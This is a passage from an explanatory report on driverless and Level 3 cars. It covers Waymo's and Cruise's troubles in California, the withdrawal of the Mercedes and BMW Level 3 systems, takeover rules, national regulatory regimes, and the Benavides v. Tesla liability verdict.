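Even if some of these incursions had ended in crashes, the average crash rate would barely have changed. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through an active closure, and people crash equally often there and elsewhere. Suppose a robotaxi crashes a fifth as often as a person on ordinary roads but ten times as often in closures. Its overall crash rate would be about 0.21 of the human rate (0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10). The company could truthfully advertise 79% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though its cars would be ten times as likely to crash where people are repairing the road.

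A regulator has to protect the few people who bear a concentrated risk, as well as reduce the total number of injuries. The DMV's response fits the problem fairly well, because it stopped service on the roads where Waymo's trouble with construction zones was most dangerous and left the rest running. But construction zones also exist on city streets, where Waymo still drives. Lower speeds there make mistakes less dangerous, though they don't make the cones easier to interpret.

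Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He may be right about what the public will tolerate, but that standard would be too strict as a regulation because it would keep out cars that are only twice as safe, which would still save lives.

### Cruise lost every road at once

General Motors' Cruise received California's first permit for commercial driverless service in June 2022 and lost its right to operate 16 months later. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the software had not recognised where she was.

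On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states two days later, and it never resumed its driverless service in California.

Waymo has lost much less. It kept its permit and its city streets, and the DMV set out how it could return to the freeways. The difference probably has as much to do with trust as with driving, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of an incident can't rely on its account of the repair either. In both cases, though, a decision by California was followed by a halt across the country. Using the same software everywhere lets a company expand quickly, as Waymo has, but the company can then hardly tell Arizona that a fault is serious only in California.

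Driverless mileage in the state rose from 672,000 miles in June to August 2023 to more than a million in September to November, according to the Commission's figures, even though Cruise was absent for the last five weeks of the later period.

### Floods, snow and airports

Weather can close a service for a day without any change to its permit. In May 2026, one day before its first freeway suspension, Waymo stopped all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because some cars had driven into flooded areas. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo had issued a recall over flooding two weeks earlier. Waymo's approved domain in California includes all rain, so the permitted limits here are wider than what the company is willing to attempt. Floodwater is hard to judge from a car because its surface can be just as flat at half a metre deep as at a few centimetres.

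Progress on snow is less visible. Settled snow, which Waymo's Californian operating domain excludes, will matter much more in Denver, where the public service is just starting its first winter. If settled snow stopped the cars there on 15 days a year, the service would still run on 96% of days. That would suit occasional passengers, but people who had sold their cars would be stranded on those 15 days, when buses are also likely to be disrupted.

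The obstacle at airports is often permission, because each airport authority sets its own terms and state approval isn't enough. In January 2026 Waymo could serve five airports in California (San Francisco, San José, Palo Alto, San Carlos and Santa Monica), but not Los Angeles International, the state's busiest. Limits on freeway driving can also make airport access less useful. Waymo can still take passengers to San Francisco International, but the usual route is by freeway.

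How a car behaves at the limits of its domain also matters, however wide that domain is. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash after a Waymo stopped just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. In Miami, roadworks sent another Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a truck towed it away. Expansion should make such stops rarer because fewer trips come near the boundary of a larger area, but construction can still create new limits inside that area overnight.

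### Two readings, and the figures that would separate them

An optimist can point out that Waymo opened in nine metropolitan areas in eight months and carried a record number of Californians in September, despite having no freeway service for most of the summer. Reported collisions in the state fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though the cars drove 18% further. On this reading, roadworks and blackouts are ordinary engineering problems, which engineers fix once for the whole fleet before moving on to rarer ones.

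Sceptics reply that every city has roadworks, fires and power cuts, so Waymo will face these problems wherever it expands. The construction-zone incidents recurred after a recall meant to fix them. San Francisco's dispatchers had also waited on Waymo's emergency line in June 2025, six months before the blackout, making five calls that totalled 38 minutes without an effective response. If each new city brings more situations that need a person's judgment, Waymo's costs and disruptions could grow along with its service area.

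The evidence so far supports the optimists on how widely driverless service can spread, but the sceptics on whether it can run without human help. Both groups would expect service in more cities by 2028, so the figures below would test their views better than the number of cities. The thresholds are judgments, except those for mileage, which are calculated from annual growth of 100% and 50%.

| Figure | Latest | Late 2028, if the optimists are right | Late 2028, if the sceptics are right |
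|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's share of California's miles | 0.04% | 0.16% or more | Under 0.1% |
| Miles without a rider | 47.9% | Below 40% | Still close to half |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | Below 2.5, including in new areas | 4 or more |
| Freeway rides | Suspended | Back for at least a year without another halt | Still suspended, or halted a third time |
| Emergency calls to Waymo in a major outage | About five minutes each in December 2025 | Answered within 30 seconds | Long waits again |
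| Service in settled snow | Outside the Californian domain | Driverless rides through most of a Denver winter | Closed until the roads are clear |

Stops per 1,000 miles is probably the best single measure in the table, because it has to fall if the cars are becoming more independent. But Waymo could also lower it by letting cars proceed without requesting help, which would be an improvement only if proceeding were the right decision. The measure therefore has to be read together with collisions and incursions into closed roads.

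Under the 2024 decision, California's reporting rules require companies to file data on collisions, citations, complaints and stoppages. A car that drives through a road closure without stopping or hitting anything may go unreported unless someone complains or a police officer writes a ticket. The DMV could ask Waymo how many active closures its cars pass and how many they wrongly enter. If the cars passed 3,000 in a row without entering one, the DMV could be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000, provided that those 3,000 were as varied as the closures the cars will meet next.

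## Who is answerable: Level 3 cars, approval rules and liability

When a Waymo drives past the cones into a closed lane, California's DMV takes the matter up with Waymo. When a supervised Ford or Tesla does the same, a police officer tickets the driver. This difference affects which cars companies build, because a carmaker selling Level 2 leaves most of the blame for bad driving with its customers, while a robotaxi company has no driver to share it with. At Level 3, responsibility shifts during the trip, so Level 3 is a good test of whether technology or responsibility is holding carmakers back.

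A court can convict someone of a driving offence or order someone to pay an injured person, and a regulator can order a recall. These responsibilities don't always fall on the same party. In Germany, an injured person can claim against the car's registered keeper, in practice against the keeper's insurer, whether a human or the system was driving. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the carmaker. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is roughly right about the commercial risk but oversimplifies the law.

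### What Mercedes and BMW sold

Only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had put Level 3 cars on sale by August 2025, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a Virginia Tech review whose funders include General Motors and the insurer State Farm. Honda was first, in Japan in 2021. The table describes the two German systems and draws on electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The American limits come from WardsAuto, the American price from InsideEVs and BMW's exclusions from BMWBlog.

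| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Roads | Motorways in Germany, and freeways in California and Nevada | Motorways in Germany |
| Top speed | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph (64 km/h) in the United States | 60 km/h |
| Some conditions it could not handle | Normal motorway speeds, and freeways in other American states | Roadworks, toll plazas, rain, and wintry weather below 3°C |
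| Price | $2,500 a year in the United States | €6,000 |

Within those limits, German law lets a Level 3 driver read a book or watch a film in slow traffic, as heise online's *Autonomous Driving* explains. BMW's system also worked at night, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023).

Suppose a BMW owner is reading in a traffic jam when it starts to rain. The car signals the owner to take over, and its warnings become more urgent. UN Regulation 157, the international technical rule for such systems, gives the owner at least ten seconds to respond, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If the owner doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. Mercedes also designed Drive Pilot to call the emergency services and unlock the doors. If another car suddenly cuts in, there is no time to alert the owner,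 so the system has to brake by itself.

A crash during the ten-second handover is awkward for a court to judge. The owner becomes the driver again only when they take the wheel. If they do so in the sixth second and swerve into another car in the eighth, the recorder that Regulation 157 requires will show that a human was in control, but not whether six seconds were enough for someone who had been reading to understand the traffic. The answer could decide whether the driver, the carmaker or both should pay.

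### Why BMW and Mercedes gave up their first systems

BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed. The limits in the table explain much of the low demand. A commuter who spends half an hour a day in slow motorway traffic, 220 days a year, would get 110 hours of free time a year. Over five years, BMW's €6,000 price for Level 3 works out at about €11 an hour. If rain, roadworks and faster traffic cut the usable time to ten minutes a day, that rises to about €33 an hour. The supervised package in BMW's iX3 costs €1,450 and works at up to 130 km/h.

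Mercedes had a faster system but still found too few buyers. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, customers saw little appeal in a system that worked only up to 95 km/h and might require them to take over within seconds. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that Level 3 certification in the United States was complex because it had to be done state by state.

The supervised replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, starts an early-access programme in selected Californian cities this month, Walford reports. It already has a lidar. To make it a Level 3 system, Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power, so that the car could keep driving after a fault until the driver was ready to take over. A Level 2 car can do without much of this equipment because its driver is supposed to be ready at all times. Some of the extra cost of Level 3 therefore comes from equipment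 that does the driver's job, and would remain even if carmakers faced no lawsuits.

### Who is still trying

Mercedes plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would cover most motorway driving, but has given no date. According to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026), General Motors intends to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then move to its large petrol SUVs and pickups. The company has set no date for the later models. General Motors and Ford are both attempting Level 3 after the first German systems failed commercially, and can learn from the speed limits that made those systems unattractive.

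China is further along with permits than with sales. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. A fleet of the Arcfox cars has driven on designated routes since January, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, and had covered more than 150,000 km (about 93,000 miles) by 16 October, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Human drivers in the American cities that IIHS studied would average about 0.4 police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would show very little about safety.

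The ministry is working on a second batch of approvals (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). Volkswagen received a permit in Hefei in October and hopes to deliver its first Level 3 functions there in the second half of 2027, but the permit covers only testing, not sales (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). The forecast that Level 3 will exceed a third of the Chinese market by 2030 therefore depends on cars that ordinary buyers can't yet get.

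### Time returned, and ten seconds' notice

Supporters of Level 3 argue that it is the first level at which a private owner can use driving time for something else. Drivers using Level 2 often look away anyway, as the Volvo study found. Supporters therefore think it is better to build a car that lets drivers look away than to sell one that depends on them watching the road.

The test-track experiments also offer a safety argument, since none of the drivers crashed when the car asked them to take over, while some of those who got no warning did. The maker of a Level 3 car has to design for hazards the driver hasn't seen. Earlier studies reviewed by Hua and colleagues suggest that about seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover, three seconds less than Regulation 157 allows.

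The argument against the seven seconds is that it is an average, while the time a driver needs to take over varies with the person and the road. Hua and colleagues think ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but perhaps too short in complicated traffic or after an absorbing one. They find no generally accepted safe limit. They also report misuse that no handover time could allow for, such as drivers sleeping, leaving their seats or using the system while drunk.

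If a driver never responds, the car stops by itself. A driver who grabs the wheel too soon may be a greater risk, because they take control from a system that was still working. Carmakers could reduce this risk by checking where drivers are looking before handing over control, and China will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether drivers are ready.

Stopping is also risky, and the risk grows with speed. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres and needs another 163 to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the limit under Regulation 157. If it stops in its lane, it becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Fords with BlueCruise hit at night. If 100,000 such cars each made 200 takeover requests a year and drivers ignored one request in 1,000, there would be 20,000 of these stops a year. A car that could reach the hard shoulder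 by itself would avoid most of the danger, but it would be doing much of what Level 4 requires.

Neither side can cite a crash record to support its case. Hua and colleagues say little is known about how safe Level 3 is in real traffic, and because the German systems are being pulled back, much of the evidence will now have to come from China.

### How the rules treat each level

Most countries outside North America and China follow UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a design before the carmaker sells it. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the carmaker declares that its car meets federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards.

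| Place | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries using UN rules | Approval under Regulation 171 | At Level 3, approval under Regulation 157, plus national law that allows its use |
| United States | Self-certification | Self-certification, plus state rules on using the cars |
| China | Mandatory standard for new models from January 2027 | Official approval for each pilot model, and a mandatory standard from July 2027 |
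| Britain | Approval as driver assistance | Authorisation as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |

Regulation 171 allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts itself, provided the car monitors the driver constantly. Approval under it lets BMW offer its motorway assistant in 60 countries. Regulation 157 now allows Level 3 cars to change lanes and travel at up to 130 km/h, but each country must first write the regulation into national law. S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have. A carmaker with both systems ready could therefore sell the driver-supervised one across a far larger market, even if the Level 3 system drove better.

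The UN's vehicle-rules body has also been drafting a broader regulation for Level 3 and above, with a vote planned for June 2026. Under the draft, carmakers would have to supply a safety case, run a safety management system and report on how their cars perform after launch. This would help regulate systems that work beyond motorways, which Regulation 157 doesn't cover. Who pays after a crash would still depend on national law.

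The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems when Hua and colleagues wrote. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights to cars without manual controls. These changes matter to companies building cars without steering wheels, but they would not change who is responsible. American carmakers thus need no federal approval for Level 2 or Level 3 systems, yet nearly all the systems they sell are Level 2.

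China is tightening its rules. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes a new Level 2 standard that makes the driver responsible at all times, bans automatic lane changes across solid lines and requires systems to lock drivers out for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations. The ministry considers the standard's requirements for driver monitoring and operational design domains stricter than those in Regulation 171. Gasgoo also says that systems following a navigation route must disengage before junctions. That is hard to reconcile with its expectation that carmakers will go on selling systems for city driving. If the rule applies to city driving, Level 2 will cover fewer Chinese roads than it does now.

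The companion standard for Levels 3 and 4 requires simulation, track tests and road tests, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). S&P Global says China forbids hands-free driving even at Level 3. A driver there could look away from the road but not hold a book, which would remove much of the benefit.

Britain has the clearest rules on who is answerable when a car drives itself for part of a trip. Its 2024 Act calls the person in the driver's seat a *user-in-charge* and protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is on. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user must still insure the car and respond to a takeover request, and loses the protection if the time for responding runs out. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and pursue the carmaker later, so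 an injured cyclist need not prove a software fault. The government has aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, and until then the scheme remains largely untested.

California has dealt with the simpler problem of a traffic offence by a car with no driver. Since 2026, police have been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can then ask for video and for data on speed, braking and steering.

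The notice is more like a report than a speeding ticket, because its effect depends on what the California DMV does next. It still gives the DMV a useful record when a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything. The DMV has also introduced the term "end user" for someone who owns or leases a driverless car but did not make its driving system, to separate their duties from the manufacturer's. That distinction will matter more as private buyers receive cars like the Cybercab.

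### The Benavides verdict

Level 2 doesn't fully protect a carmaker from liability either. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

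In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mainly at fault but assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

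The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had designed the car badly and had not warned its owner adequately. Florida courts can judge a design by whether it is as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs said the car lacked a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge, in a pretrial opinion, mentioned a 2016 advertising video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

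Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that the missing features were not standard in 2019, that braking for objects outside the lane could cause needless stops, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

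General Motors had been selling Super Cruise with both a road restriction and a driver camera since 2017, which weakens the point about industry standards. The point about causation is stronger, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and might have crashed in any car. Tesla's share of the blame depends on whether he would have searched for his phone at that speed if automatic steering had been unavailable on that road, or if the car had warned him as soon as he looked down.

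Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to restrict such claims died in committee in March, but that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

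After the verdict, a carmaker can no longer assume that an inattentive driver will take all the blame for a crash at Level 2. Even if the verdict is upheld, though, it won't make carmakers responsible for every such crash. The jury punished particular design choices in a 2019 car, and another jury could weigh them differently.

### Is Level 2 favoured for safety or for blame?

Regulators have a reasonable safety argument for approving supervised cars more readily, because a human can catch a system's mistakes. But they can't have based this preference on crash records, since studies of partial automation found no convincing benefit and Level 3 has hardly any record to compare. Legal differences better explain why 60 countries accept supervised systems and only a handful accept Level 3. Regulation 171, which covers supervised systems, fits traffic laws that already assume a responsible driver,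 whereas Level 3 requires each country to decide how its laws apply when the driver is reading.

Liability isn't the only thing shaping the market, though. Germany had settled the legal questions well enough for Mercedes and BMW to start selling Level 3 systems, and they withdrew them because the systems cost too much and did too little. Ordinary liability may also be affordable. If a million cars each drove 5,000 miles a year with the system on and had one major collision every 5.3 million miles, Tesla's figure for FSD, they would have about 940 collisions a year. At an assumed $200,000 each, paying for all of them would cost about $190 per car a year. A single punitive award the size of the one in Benavides would add $200 per car. Carmakers therefore have most reason to fear the rare enormous verdict, which is also the hardest cost to insure or predict.

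In May 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover accidents for a year when owners properly use its supervised city-driving system. The system's automation level doesn't change and the driver remains legally responsible, but BYD carries part of the financial risk. The offer apparently excludes drivers who let go of the wheel or look away, so those most likely to crash may get nothing. A similar promise for automated parking raised the share of owners using it from 21% to 93%, according to Gasgoo.

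The rules therefore favour Level 2 mainly because it keeps the driver responsible, as in an ordinary car. Cost and narrow operating limits have done at least as much to keep Level 3 rare. This could change. Cheaper sensors and a 130 km/h limit would make Level 3 more practical, while verdicts like Benavides and guarantees like BYD's would reduce the protection from liability that Level 2 gives carmakers. Carmakers would then have less to lose by telling customers that they may look away from the road.
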